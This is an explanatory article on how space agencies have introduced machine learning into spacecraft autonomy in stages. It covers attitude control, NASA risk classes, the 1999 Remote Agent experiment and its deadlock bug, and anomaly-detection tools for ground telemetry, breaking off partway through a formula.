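# Bringing machine learning into spacecraft autonomy in stages, from ground support to flight control

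## How spacecraft are controlled and how missions limit risk

Spacecraft autonomy is the ability of a spacecraft to choose its own actions, within limits that its operators set, without waiting for instructions from Earth. Engineers have written most of this software by hand, as explicit rules and equations. In machine learning, a program instead learns its behaviour from examples or from trial and error. Space agencies and companies have introduced learned software slowly and roughly in stages, beginning with tools that advise engineers on the ground and reaching, in 2025 and 2026, neural networks that control a satellite's orientation. They have been cautious because a large science spacecraft can cost billions of dollars, astronauts have repaired only a handful of craft after launch, and one wrong command can end a mission.

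Engineers divide a spacecraft into two parts: the bus, which is the platform that keeps the craft powered, pointed and in contact with Earth, and the payload, which is the set of instruments it carries. A mission usually loses the whole craft if the bus fails, but only pictures if a camera fails.

### The control cycle

Attitude control means turning a spacecraft to a chosen orientation and holding it there. It is flight-critical, meaning that its failure can lose the spacecraft or its mission. A spacecraft that points the wrong way may lose both the sunlight on its solar panels and its radio link to Earth, even if every component still works. Attitude control software is part of guidance, navigation and control (GNC) software, which chooses a path, estimates position and orientation, and commands the wheels or thrusters. On a typical satellite, the attitude software runs a loop several times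 a second.

The control loop starts with sensors. A star tracker photographs the sky and matches the pattern of stars to a catalogue, which gives the spacecraft's orientation to within a few thousandths of a degree. It can fail to get a reading when the spacecraft spins fast or stray sunlight enters the camera. Gyroscopes measure the rate of rotation many times a second, but their errors build up over time. A program called the state estimator uses the gyroscope readings to predict the current orientation, then corrects the prediction whenever a star tracker reading arrives. It gives more weight to the source that engineers expect to have smaller errors.

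The controller then compares this estimate with the orientation in the mission plan and computes a torque, or turning force. For rotation about a single axis the textbook law is

τ = −k_p θ − k_d ω

where τ is the torque, θ the pointing error, ω the rate of rotation, and k_p and k_d two positive constants that an engineer chooses. The first term pushes the craft back towards its target, harder the further off it is. The second brakes the motion so that the craft does not swing past and oscillate. Anyone who knows the craft's moment of inertia can work out from those two constants how fast it will settle. A learned attitude controller replaces this formula, and with it that easy calculation.

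Reaction wheels usually supply the torque. A motor speeds up a heavy wheel in one direction and the body of the craft turns in the other. The sensors measure the result and the loop repeats. Small steady forces such as the pressure of sunlight gradually drive the wheels towards their maximum speed. The craft must then slow them by firing thrusters or, in Earth orbit, by using electric coils to push against the planet's magnetic field.

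### What happens on the ground and what happens on board

People on the ground make most of the decisions about a mission. They read the telemetry (temperatures, voltages and other measurements sent down by the spacecraft), work out the spacecraft's trajectory from radio tracking and plan the coming days. They then test a list of timed commands in a simulator and transmit it. The spacecraft carries out these commands while also running functions that cannot wait for the ground, such as attitude control.

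Which decisions cannot wait for controllers on Earth depends partly on distance. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions. A rover entering the Martian atmosphere reaches the ground in about seven minutes. Even when the planets are closest, a warning and its reply would take about six of those seven minutes. Most of the time, the delay is long enough that the rover has landed or crashed before the first signal of its entry reaches Earth. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Amini, Azari and colleagues, 2020) gives a general rule: a decision has to move on board when the craft or its surroundings can change faster than a full round of telemetry, analysis and commanding can be completed, and nobody can predict events well enough to script them. Low data rates and long gaps between contacts lengthen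 that round, as well as light delay. One proposed Mercury lander would spend six weeks of night without any contact.

Deep Impact, a NASA probe that struck Comet Tempel 1 in July 2005, is an example of this rule. At 10 km/s, the impactor would cross the comet's width of about 7 km in under a second. Nobody could determine the comet's size, shape and orbit well enough from Earth to aim in advance, so the impactor carried navigation software that used the impactor's own images to steer. Amini and colleagues add that mission staff could model and supervise the software's decisions well enough to trust it, a condition that recurs throughout the history of learned software.

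Spacecraft also have onboard software, called fault protection, that detects faults and responds to them, often by putting the craft into safe mode. In this simple, stable state, the craft typically switches off its instruments, turns its solar panels to the Sun and waits for instructions. Some fault protection guards a single activity. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites the Curiosity rover on Mars, whose software compares the rover's state with preset limits eight times a second during a drive and stops the wheels if, for example, the rover tilts too far. Jupiter's radiation repeatedly triggered safe mode on the Galileo orbiter, and its fault protection kept it at an orientation that protected its instruments from heat and cold while operators had no control.

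Safe mode lets a mission survive a good deal of bad software, but it works reliably only when the craft has time to pause. The asteroid probe Dawn, whose ion engine had to thrust gently for months, lost four days of thrust in safe mode and reached its first planned orbit at Ceres 26 days late, as Amini and colleagues report. During a landing or a fast flyby, a pause can make the mission miss its main goal. Safe mode also needs working attitude control, so a mission that lets an experimental program control the reaction wheels must keep a conventional controller in reserve and have a dependable way to switch to it. Runtime assurance is the general name for this arrangement, in which a simpler system overrides an untrusted controller near a safety limit.

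### Automation, autonomy and learning

NASA's definitions, quoted by Hobbs and colleagues, distinguish automation from autonomy. Automation is the controlled operation of a system "using a pre-planned set of instructions", such as a list of timed commands that turn a spacecraft to set angles. Autonomy is the capacity "to achieve goals while operating independently from external control". For example, a spacecraft given the goal of hitting a comet is autonomous if it works out its own course corrections, within the authority its operators have delegated. In fault protection, a fixed reaction to a crossed limit is automation, while choosing among recovery plans to save an observation is closer to autonomy.

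Neither idea implies machine learning. Deep Impact's navigation used image processing and orbit calculations that people had written out in full. AEGIS, the software Curiosity uses to pick rocks for its laser to sample, is also hand-written. It finds the outlines of rocks in an image and ranks them by properties that scientists choose. Amini and colleagues report that it hit the preferred kind of outcrop over 93% of the time, against 24% for aiming blind. Successful autonomy in space has therefore mostly relied on hand-written software, and we can infer little from it about how a learned program would have performed in its place.

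Neural networks are the most common kind of learned program in spaceflight. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, an algorithm runs the network on many examples with known answers, such as images that people have labelled "cloud" or "clear", and adjusts the weights after each batch to reduce the error. In reinforcement learning, the network acts as a controller, usually in a simulator, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour actions that earn a higher numerical reward, for instance for a smaller pointing error. Engineers can freeze the weights before launch so that the network does not keep learning in orbit.

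Engineers write flight code by hand, refining each requirement into program logic, and testers check the finished code against the requirements line by line. Testers also measure coverage, or how much of the code the tests have exercised. In civil aviation, the most critical software has to pass tests that drive every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, to each possible outcome. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Alwyn Goodloe of NASA's Langley Research Center explains why this approach does not work for neural networks, where "the data is the algorithm". A network contains few branches and performs much the same multiplications whatever the input, so a handful of tests can exercise all the code and reveal almost nothing about how it will behave on the next input. One substitute measure counts how many units the tests have activated, but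 it is easy to satisfy, and Goodloe finds it not very meaningful. Testers can also score the network on examples held back from training, but the result is a statistical statement about inputs that resemble those examples.

Some tasks have no precise requirement to test against. Goodloe gives the example of recognizing a hummingbird in an image, where nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels count as one. Goodloe contrasts this with aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers know how to build a conventional system and can state what a correct one must do. Attitude control seems closer to collision avoidance, because engineers can test a requirement such as bringing the pointing error below a tenth of a degree within two minutes without ever exceeding a given rate of turn. The more dangerous task may therefore be easier to specify, which complicates any simple ranking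 of learned functions from easy to hard.

Trained models have two weaknesses. One is distribution shift, when a change such as an aging camera makes the inputs in flight differ from the training data. The other is the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between the simulator in which a controller trained and the spacecraft it must fly. Both are worse in space because there is little data from the places missions go. In 2018, NASA held a workshop with over 80 people from industry, universities and the agency. They concluded that the training data and models their proposed missions would need did not exist for the destinations, and that data from Earth did not necessarily represent those places. They also judged that the RAD750, a radiation-hardened processor NASA has long relied on, could not handle the autonomy future missions need.

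### How agencies grade risk

The basic tool for assessing risk is a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and consequence, described in NASA's *Guidelines for Risk Management* (2017), which were written for the agency's software verification programme. Hobbs and colleagues reproduce the probability ranges for the likelihood scores, which rise in steps of 20 percentage points from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (above 80%). Consequence is also scored on five levels, with separate scales for performance, human safety, assets, schedule and cost.

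These bins are better suited to managing a project than to approving a flight controller, because a 1% chance of losing the spacecraft and a 19% chance both score 1. NASA's Ames Research Center partly addressed this problem in its *Risk Management Process Requirements* (NASA, 2018), which ranked unlikely but severe outcomes above likely but minor ones. That document expired in March 2023. In November 2024, NASA replaced the 2011 edition of its agency-wide *Risk Management Handbook* with a second version (NASA, 2024).

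NASA uses a separate system to sort whole robotic missions into four classes by how much risk each may take, set out in the directive *Risk Classification for NASA Payloads* (NASA, 2024). The current edition took effect on 1 November 2024, replacing one from April 2021, and expires on 31 October 2032.

| Mission class | Tolerance for risk | Priority | Usual length of primary mission | Faults that the design should tolerate | Class of flight software |
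|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lowest | Very high | Over 5 years | Those that would defeat mission objectives, injure people or damage other property | B |
| B | Low | High | 3 to 5 years | Those that threaten mission success, people or other property | B |
| C | Moderate | Medium | 1 to 3 years | Those that threaten people or other property; mission success at the project's discretion | B |
| D | High | Lower | Under 1 year | Those that threaten people or other property | C |

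No single row determines a mission's class, so a ten-year mission can be Class C and a two-month one Class A if the other factors justify it. For a Class D mission, the fault-tolerance rule in the bottom row protects others but not the mission itself. NASA can also accept more risk than Class D allows, or give an instrument a higher-risk class than the spacecraft carrying it, so an experimental payload can fly on an otherwise low-risk mission.

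The class letters do not correspond to failure rates, so no fixed factor can convert a success on a Class D mission into the odds of success on a Class A mission. In slides on the previous edition, NASA (2023) described a Class A mission as one that accepts enormous budget and schedule risks to bring technical risk as close to zero as possible, and called the differences between classes more psychological and cultural than quantitative. Leitner and Hyde, in *Modernizing NASA's Risk Classification System*, trace the system to a time when every new NASA mission was a one-of-a-kind build.

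The last column of the table uses a separate set of letters for software. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, the current rule dates from March 2022 and expires in March 2027. Software Class A covers human spaceflight. Class B covers what a robotic craft needs to operate and meet its main objectives, including GNC, fault protection and primary instruments. Class C covers mission data processing, secondary instruments and most software for CubeSats (small satellites built from standard 10 cm cubes). Class D includes ground software that supports decisions in "non-mission critical situations", and Classes E and F cover design studies and office computing. Lower classes have fewer requirements. A Class E prototype has to move up to the class that fits its use before anyone tests it in flight. Whether software is safety-critical is judged separately, based on a hazard analysis.

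The US military's safety standard, as Hobbs and colleagues summarise it, grades software by how bad a failure would be and also by how much control the software has, which is only implicit in NASA's letter grades. The levels of control range from software with no effect on safety, through software that influences a decision, to software with autonomous control.

### The staged path on two scales

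Staging combines these two kinds of grading. The first ranks functions by how critical they are. At the low end, learned software advises a person, who makes the decision. In the middle, it runs part of the payload, where an error can lose data. At the high end, it performs flight control. The second ranks missions by how much risk they may take. Low-budget satellites can take a lot, as can spacecraft in an extended mission, the period after they have met their main objectives. A major science craft in its primary mission can take very little. NASA's directive has no separate risk class for extended missions and provides for a change of class only during a project's formulation, so the extra tolerance comes from the operators' judgement that they have less to lose.

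| Example | Function | Mission | Effect of a wrong output | NASA software class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground program that flags odd telemetry | Advice | Major science craft | Engineers miss a fault or chase a false alarm | D, or C if controllers use it for monitoring |
| Filter that discards cloudy images | Payload | CubeSat | Good images lost | C |
| Neural network that commands the reaction wheels | Flight control | Major science craft | Loss of power, contact or the craft | B |

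The telemetry program can start on a valuable mission because it cannot act. The wheel controller is harder, and the obvious approach is to fly it first on a CubeSat, where the same function would normally drop to software Class C. Even there, the classification depends on judgement; NASA's list of past classifications, for example, puts Starling, a mission of several CubeSats, in Class B. Shadow mode is a step between advice and control, in which the software runs on live data and records what it would do without acting. Hobbs and colleagues recommend such gradual steps, and their STAR levels grade an autonomous system by its technical readiness and how far its operators trust it.

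In terms of the risk matrix, staging first reduces the consequence of a failure. Nobody can calculate beforehand how likely a network is to fail in orbit, so a mission limits the damage a failure can do, then flies the network and counts the failures. If a controller completes 30 independent and alike manoeuvres without a fault, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still nearly 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 faultless manoeuvres.

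The count applies only to the same software doing the same job. A cloud filter's success is not evidence that a wheel controller will work, because the controller has different weights and inputs and fails in a different way. The filter's success shows at most that the processor survives radiation and that the team can load and update a network safely. Moving the same type of controller from a CubeSat to a larger craft is a smaller change, but the new wheels and moment of inertia will probably require retraining, which strictly speaking produces a new program.

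A good flight record does not guarantee that later missions will adopt an autonomous function. Amini and colleagues, many of them engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, were arguing for more investment in autonomy when they reviewed the Mars rovers, Deep Impact, the comet probe Stardust and the Earth Observing-1 satellite. They found that later NASA missions did not regularly use autonomous functions that had already worked in flight, and they blamed the agency's institutional culture.

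## The first phased plans and the Remote Agent flight, 1997 to 2010

In 1997, Richard Doyle of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) published a plan for moving decisions from the ground to the spacecraft in phases. The plan appeared in *The Emergence of Spacecraft Autonomy*, an invited paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. The main aim was to save money. A 1995 study had estimated that autonomy could cut the cost of operating future JPL missions by as much as 60%, and that a mission with many flybys, like Galileo, could save $30 million a year on commanding alone.

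In the first phase, spacecraft would take over their own engineering functions: planning activities and managing resources, detecting and resolving faults, and guidance, navigation and control. Doyle expected NASA spacecraft to have demonstrated these functions working together, without ground support, by 2000. The phase also included a little scientific decision-making, based on techniques such as trainable object recognition, in which software learns from examples what to look for. Scientists on the ground would still set the priorities, but if the software spotted something they had already identified as interesting, such as a small moon, it could schedule extra pictures before the spacecraft flew past.

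In the next phase, some of the scientists' judgement would also move on board. Programs for pattern recognition, classification and data mining would pick out the data worth attention, and Doyle expected data selected this way to make up a significant part of what spacecraft sent home by 2005. Harder engineering tasks, such as landing on comets and asteroids, would come in the same period.

Doyle's plan took up spacecraft functions in nearly the reverse order of the staged path. It began with the bus and left most decisions about the payload for later. It had no stage in which software advised engineers on the ground, since one of its aims was to need fewer of them. But the software for the engineering functions was mostly planning and reasoning programs, although neural networks were also candidates. Trainable recognition entered through the payload, which is also where the staged path first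 lets learned software act on board. The two agree on the order of missions, as Doyle relied on NASA's New Millennium programme, which flew spacecraft mainly to test new technology.

Doyle attached a condition to the savings: they would be real only if several missions shared the cost of developing the software.

### From flight software to experiment

The plan's showcase was Remote Agent, a program that JPL and NASA's Ames Research Center built to run a spacecraft from goals instead of timed commands. It flew in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, the first New Millennium mission, which carried 12 new technologies, including an ion engine. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) is the team's account of the project.

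Remote Agent was originally part of Deep Space 1's flight software. In March 1997, the project switched to software based on Mars Pathfinder's and cut Remote Agent back to an experiment of at most six days. Developing it had cost about $5 million by then, and the experiment cost another $3 million. The change reduced the testing required, because an experiment did not have to meet the standards for flight software, as Havelund, Lowry and colleagues point out in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*.

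The project limited the damage that Remote Agent could do. Remote Agent ran on top of the conventional software, so it could request a turn, but the ordinary attitude control software carried it out. A single command, from the ground or from fault protection, would shut Remote Agent off. The team set it to react to faults slightly sooner than fault protection did, so that it could try to fix them first. If it took too long, fault protection would end the experiment and deal with the fault.

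### How the parts worked together

Operators gave Remote Agent a list of goals. The list for the flight had only two: spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit from pictures of asteroids, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. A small program called the mission manager selected the goals for the coming period and passed them to the planner.

The planner represented the mission as parallel timelines for components and conditions such as the camera, the engine and the craft's orientation. It filled them with blocks of time, each standing for an activity or a state, following engineers' rules about which blocks could go together. For example, a block of engine thrust had to fall within a block of constant pointing, have engine standby immediately before and after it, and have 2,416 watts of power available. The planner started with an incomplete plan and added the blocks that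 the rules required. When it reached a contradiction, it went back to an earlier choice and tried another. It queried the navigation software for asteroids to photograph and the attitude control software for the length of each turn. A finished plan had 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) gives the processor's speed as 20 MHz.

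The executive broke each activity into commands and sent them to the flight software. It worked to reach states and hold them for a required time. If the plan required the camera to stay on for an hour and the camera went off, the executive would turn it back on.

The diagnosis program, Livingstone, received a copy of every command, along with sensor readings that other software had reduced to simple categories such as "high" or "low". Its model listed the possible conditions of each component. A power switch, for instance, could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off, and the sensor on that switch could fail too. Livingstone used the model to predict the readings that should follow each command. If the real readings differed, it searched for the most likely combination of conditions consistent with both the commands and the readings. Nearly every component also had an "unknown" condition for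 failures nobody had foreseen.

If the camera failed to switch on, Livingstone would report the likely cause to the executive, which would request a repair. Livingstone would then search the same model for the easiest way to restore the required state, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. Plans had enough slack for small repairs to finish without disturbing later activities. If every repair failed, the executive would drop the rest of the plan, put the craft on standby and send the planner a description of its degraded condition. The planner would then make a new plan for the goals that were still achievable. If the problem was too serious for a new plan, the software would wait for help from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

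Engineers wrote Remote Agent's planning rules and component models by hand, and it did not adjust them from data or experience, so none of this was machine learning. The hand-written rules allowed a kind of test that a neural network would not. A fault could force the planner to start again at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day flight. By reading the rules, the team identified 25 moments at which the structure of the plan would change, and they tested 88 start times at, near or between those moments. They found two new bugs and calculated that the planner would fail to produce a plan at about 0.5% of start times.

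### The flight and its simulated faults

The team originally wanted to build confidence with a 12-hour trial before a six-day test of the whole system. The trial would use a plan made on the ground and leave the ion engine off. In March 1999 the project limited the engine to 12 hours of thrust and forbade Remote Agent to switch off the camera, because of concerns about temperature. The team compressed the six-day test into two days. On 6 May, before the experiment had begun, Deep Space 1 went into safe mode. Recovery took about a week, and the project needed another week to prepare for an asteroid flyby in July. With only one week left, the project skipped the 12-hour trial. Bernard and colleagues take this decision as strong evidence of the project's confidence in Remote Agent, but lack of time explains it at least as well.

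The team could not count on a real fault occurring during the experiment, so they simulated four faults by feeding Remote Agent false readings. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes how Remote Agent handled them.

| Simulated fault | Date | What Remote Agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Camera switch stuck on | 17 May | Tried repeatedly to turn the camera off, then made a new plan that allowed for the power it was using |
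| Electronics unit not communicating | 21 May | Reset the unit |
| Faulty sensor | 21 May | Traced the odd reading to the sensor, not to the device it measured |
| Thruster valve stuck closed | 21 May | Worked out from the pointing error that one of two valves had stuck, and switched to a set of thrusters that avoided both |

The four-day gap in the table was unplanned. Remote Agent took control on the morning of Monday 17 May, handled the camera fault, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off on schedule. Telemetry showed that the program was still running but had stopped carrying out its plan. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect more information and then ended the run, with about 70% of the objectives met.

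### The timing bug

The executive ran several tasks at once by switching the processor between them. Two of these tasks, here called A and B, depended on signals from each other. Each signal also raised a counter, so that a task that had been busy when a signal arrived could notice it afterwards. Havelund and colleagues reconstruct what went wrong:

1. Task A compared the counter with the value it had saved earlier. The two matched, so no new signal had arrived, and A's next step was to go to sleep until one did.
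2. Before A went to sleep, the processor switched to task B.
3. B sent its signal, which raised the counter. A was not yet asleep, so the signal had nothing to wake.
4. The processor switched back to A. It had already checked the counter, so it went to sleep.
5. B now needed a signal that A would send only after waking, and A needed another signal from B in order to wake.

Programmers call this a deadlock. They normally prevent it with a critical section, a stretch of code during which the processor may not switch to a competing task. The check and the sleep needed to be inside a critical section, but the programmers had left it out. The executive was stuck, so it never sent the command to stop the engine.

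The bug could appear only if the processor switched tasks in the brief gap between the check and the sleep. According to JPL, the team had run the program about 3,000 times on the ground without seeing it. If flight conditions had matched those on the ground, 3,000 independent runs without a failure would have put the failure rate below about 0.1% per run, with 95% confidence. Either the flight was very unlucky or the timing on the spacecraft was different. Havelund and colleagues favour the second explanation, because the order in which tasks run is very sensitive to the operating system and to the computer's other work.

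The choice of tests made things worse. The team tested mostly on simplified simulators because the realistic ones were in such high demand that it could run only 10 tests in four weeks on one of them. It also designed its tests mainly to check the models of the spacecraft, and expected the same tests to exercise the executive and the other reasoning programs as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues later concluded that the team should have checked those programs thoroughly first, using mathematical methods where appropriate.

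One such method, model checking, had already caught the same kind of mistake. A model checker takes a simplified version of a program and explores every order in which its tasks can run, including orders that might come up once in a million tests. In 1997, researchers at Ames spent about 12 person-weeks preparing part of the executive for a model checker called SPIN. They found five errors, one of which had exactly the pattern of the later deadlock. But they were evaluating the method and did not have the resources to check the whole executive. After the study ended, the programmers wrote the code that failed in flight.

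When the Ames researchers heard about the failure, they took the source code and found the deadlock over a weekend. The test was not quite blind, because they knew the fault involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

### Completing the objectives

The Remote Agent team found the bug by Tuesday afternoon. Ron Garret, who led the development of one of Remote Agent's components, recalls in *Lisping at JPL* (2002) that having an interactive programming prompt running on the spacecraft helped greatly. Overnight the team wrote a repair and a new six-hour scenario that covered the remaining 30% of the objectives. The project accepted the scenario but decided not to send the repair to the spacecraft, because the team had not tested it enough and the bug seemed unlikely to recur in six hours.

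The second run, on Friday 21 May, also had a fault. A message about the state of the ion engine was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so Remote Agent's estimate of that state was wrong. The team knew that Remote Agent was vulnerable to lost messages but had decided that fixing this was outside the scope of an experiment. The error was harmless, and Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives. The team had still not found the cause when it reported in 2000.

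Bernard and colleagues state that Remote Agent met 100% of its objectives. Each objective was an ability, such as making a plan on board or replanning after a failure, and one success was apparently enough to meet it. None of the objectives included a failure rate. Two unplanned software faults occurred in about 35 hours of control, and one of them stopped the program. The flight was therefore good evidence that software of this kind could run a spacecraft, but weak evidence that it could do so reliably.

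### Why adoption stayed slow

The team was optimistic afterwards. Nayak and colleagues believed that NASA mission teams had become more willing to use highly autonomous systems. Bernard and colleagues listed possible uses on a Mars lander, space telescopes and experimental reusable launch vehicles.

A decade later, Chad Frost of Ames reported in *Challenges and Opportunities for Autonomous Systems in Space* (2011), a paper from a 2010 engineering symposium, that autonomy was still not standard practice. He maintained that autonomous systems had succeeded whenever missions had used them, and attributed their slow adoption partly to how managers saw them. Managers wanted to know whether the software would prevent enough mission-ending failures to make up for the new faults it might introduce. They could see what it would cost to develop, but the savings were harder to quantify. NASA tended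 to avoid risk even on cheaper missions where it had explicitly agreed to accept more. Some people outside the field got their ideas about autonomy from science fiction. NASA also had no long-term strategy for continuing the test flights that the New Millennium programme had begun.

Frost treats several of these worries as "perceived requirements", not all of them based on what missions need. But Deep Space 1 gave managers good reason to worry about reliability. Frost's summary of the flight describes 29 hours of successful autonomous operation but omits the deadlock that ended them.

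In a talk at Google, *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Garret (2012) was much more negative, calling the flight a technological success but "a political disaster" and blaming it for NASA not having flown an autonomous mission since. This goes too far, because NASA used autonomous software on the Earth Observing-1 satellite from 2003, although that satellite was in Earth orbit and Garret was mainly concerned with interplanetary craft. The deadlock also cannot explain why the project demoted Remote Agent to an experiment, since that decision came two years earlier.

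Doyle's condition about sharing costs may explain more. A mission adopting Remote Agent would have had to write and test new models of its own spacecraft. It also would not have received the reasoning programs that had flown, because after the flight the team began rewriting them from Lisp, a language popular in AI research, into C and C++. The planner also needed about an hour to respond, which was suitable for quiet cruising but too slow for a landing or a fast flyby.

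A successful demonstration did not by itself lead to operational use. Remote Agent was meant to test whether the software could do the job, but a manager choosing software for the next mission also had to know how often it would fail and how much it would cost to adapt. To provide this information, Frost proposed shared code and test procedures, and a series of flights that would start as secondary experiments on other missions and lead to small spacecraft dedicated to autonomy. Onboard planning did not reach a major Mars rover until the 2020s, with the Perseverance Onboard Planner. The software on Earth Observing-1 moved from demonstration to routine use much faster, but its operators kept using it on the same spacecraft that had tested it.

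## Anomaly detection and data analysis on the ground, from the 2000s to 2026

Although Doyle's plan left out advice to engineers on the ground, mission control was one of the first places where learned software was routinely used. It is used there mainly for anomaly detection, which means finding telemetry that differs from the spacecraft's normal behaviour.

Managers can approve this role easily, because an engineer decides what to do about anything the program flags and the older alarms keep running whether or not the program works. The ground also has the years of archived telemetry and the ordinary computers that learned software needs. Computing power on board was much scarcer. Deep Space 1, the probe that carried Remote Agent, also had a neural network called ELMER that adjusted alarm limits, but the probe's memory and processor could support it for only 10 temperature sensors (Hundman,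 Constantinou and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*).

### Fixed limits and the faults they miss

A telemetry channel is one stream of measurements, such as a battery's temperature. Mission control software traditionally watches each channel separately and raises an alarm when a reading leaves the normal range set by engineers. Policella, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Innovating Space Operations with AI*, describe common refinements. A "soft" limit gives an early warning, and a wider "hard" limit marks a more serious departure. A conditional limit depends on another channel. For example, the limit on the current a unit may draw can change with its working mode.

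Limits take little computing power, and an engineer can see at once why one has tripped. But they miss faults in which every reading stays inside its range. *Machine Learning for Reliability Engineering and Safety Applications* (Xu and Saleh, 2020) distinguishes point anomalies, which are values far from all the others, from contextual anomalies, which are ordinary values in the wrong circumstances. For example, if a fuel line's permitted range is 10 to 30 °C, a reading of 20 °C is normal while its heater is on. Two hours after the heater should have switched off, the same reading could mean that the switch has stuck. A conditional limit would catch this only if somebody had anticipated it.

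Hundman and colleagues at JPL searched the laboratory's incident reports on two missions, the Curiosity rover and the Earth satellite Soil Moisture Active Passive (SMAP), and collected 105 anomalies that were visible in telemetry. They classed 62 as point anomalies, which well-set limits would probably catch, and 43 as contextual. The true share of contextual anomalies may be higher, because an incident report exists only if somebody noticed the problem.

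### Clustering normal telemetry

NASA's Ames Research Center built the Inductive Monitoring System (IMS) to watch several channels together. Iverson (2005), in *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics*, sets out how it learns:

1. Engineers choose a group of related channels, such as three pressures, two valve positions and two temperatures. They scale the readings so that channels with large ranges do not dominate. The readings at one moment then form a single point in a space with one dimension per channel.
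2. IMS reads archived points from normal operation one at a time. It turns the first into a cluster, which is a box with a lowest and a highest allowed value for each channel.
3. For each later point, IMS finds the nearest box. If the point is inside, nothing changes.
4. If the point is outside but within a distance that engineers have set, IMS stretches the box to include it. If the point is further away, IMS starts a new box.

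In one of Iverson's examples, a box allows a pressure of 2,855.8 to 2,857.6 only while a certain valve is between 86.2% and 86.8% open. During monitoring, IMS measures how far each new point lies from the nearest box. A large distance means the combination of values did not occur in the training data, even if each value is within its own limits. Later versions also report how much each channel contributes to the distance, so the engineer knows where to look first.

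Iverson tested IMS on archived data from the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia, in 2003. A piece of foam struck the left wing about 82 seconds after launch, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Iverson trained IMS on data from four temperature sensors in each wing, recorded during 10 earlier Columbia launches. Soon after the strike, the IMS score for the left wing passed the caution level and climbed to nearly three times the score for the right wing. Controllers saw nothing unusual in the telemetry until re-entry, 17 days after launch.

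This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Iverson did the analysis after investigators had traced the damage to the left wing, and one flight provides too little data to estimate how often the same settings would raise a false alarm. An earlier warning might not have saved the crew. Engineers had seen the foam strike on film the day after launch and asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

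After the accident, NASA fitted the shuttles' wings with 132 accelerometers to detect impacts. Iverson's *Data Mining Applications for Space Mission Operations System Health Monitoring* compares IMS with the engineers who searched these data by eye after a launch of the shuttle Atlantis. The engineers found 31 possible impacts. IMS found 26 of them, including all six that the engineers rated critical, but it flagged 334 events in all. Most of the others were vibrations that shook the whole vehicle, and the developers later wrote a step to remove them automatically.

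IMS went into permanent use for the International Space Station. The station turns itself with four large gyroscopes, and some had worn out. In a test on archived data, IMS began to detect unusual behaviour more than 14 hours before one of them failed in 2002. In another test, it detected a bubble in the station's ammonia cooling system late on 2 January 2007, a week before controllers reported it. Its anomaly score also jumped on 6 January, when someone had only commanded a new temperature setting.

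Flight controllers then ran IMS live on all four gyroscopes. Once a second, it compared 13 values for each gyroscope with up to 10 months of normal data. NASA later certified a general version for any station console, along with 15 further applications. Controllers requested one of these applications after the software found signs of wear in a rotation sensor's archived data, recorded several months before the sensor was removed from service. Their request is better evidence that the software was useful than the developers' own opinion, though the test was again retrospective.

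Someone still has to decide how large a distance should trigger an alarm. The usual rule of thumb, according to Iverson, Martin and colleagues (2012) in *General Purpose Data-Driven System Monitoring for Space Operations*, is to set the threshold at about twice the standard deviation of the scores on other normal data. A more careful method plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and picks the best compromise. This requires many labelled examples of faults, which are scarce, so the team wrote scripts to simulate faults for the Ares I-X test rocket.

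### Learning a boundary around normal data

One-class classifiers also train only on normal examples, but they learn a smooth boundary instead of a set of boxes. Xu and Saleh list the one-class support vector machine among the commonly used methods. In its usual form, it gives each new point x a score:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

Here the xᵢ are training points. Each exponential measures how similar x is to xᵢ, falling from 1 when they coincide towards 0 as they move apart. Training sets the threshold ρ and the weights αᵢ, most of which are zero. The software flags any point with a negative score because it is not similar enough to the normal examples.

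An engineer has to choose two numbers, γ and ν. γ sets how tightly the boundary wraps around the examples. If γ is too large, the classifier flags normal points that it has not seen before, while a value that is too small may let the boundary enclose faults as well. ν is the largest share of training points that the boundary may leave outside. With ν at 0.1% and a million training points, the classifier can count up to 1,000 normal training points as anomalies.

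Clustering and one-class classifiers both need clean examples of normal behaviour. Policella and colleagues had too few for the atomic clocks at European Space Agency (ESA) ground stations, because the clocks were so often outside their specifications. The team tried learned methods such as pattern matching, but ended up combining predictions for one measurement with checks for broken trends and ordinary limit checks.

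### Forecasting networks

Hundman and colleagues instead predicted each channel's next value and looked for large errors. They used long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which process a sequence step by step and learn what to keep in memory and what to discard. Each channel had its own small network with two layers of 80 units. The network received the channel's last 250 values and a record of which parts of the spacecraft had sent or received commands. The commands matter because a sudden change after a command is often normal.

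The software smoothed the prediction errors, since even a good network briefly misses abrupt changes. It then chose an alarm threshold from the channel's recent errors:

ε = μ + zσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those errors. It tried values of z between 2.5 and 10 and kept the one with the highest value of

(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (n + m²)

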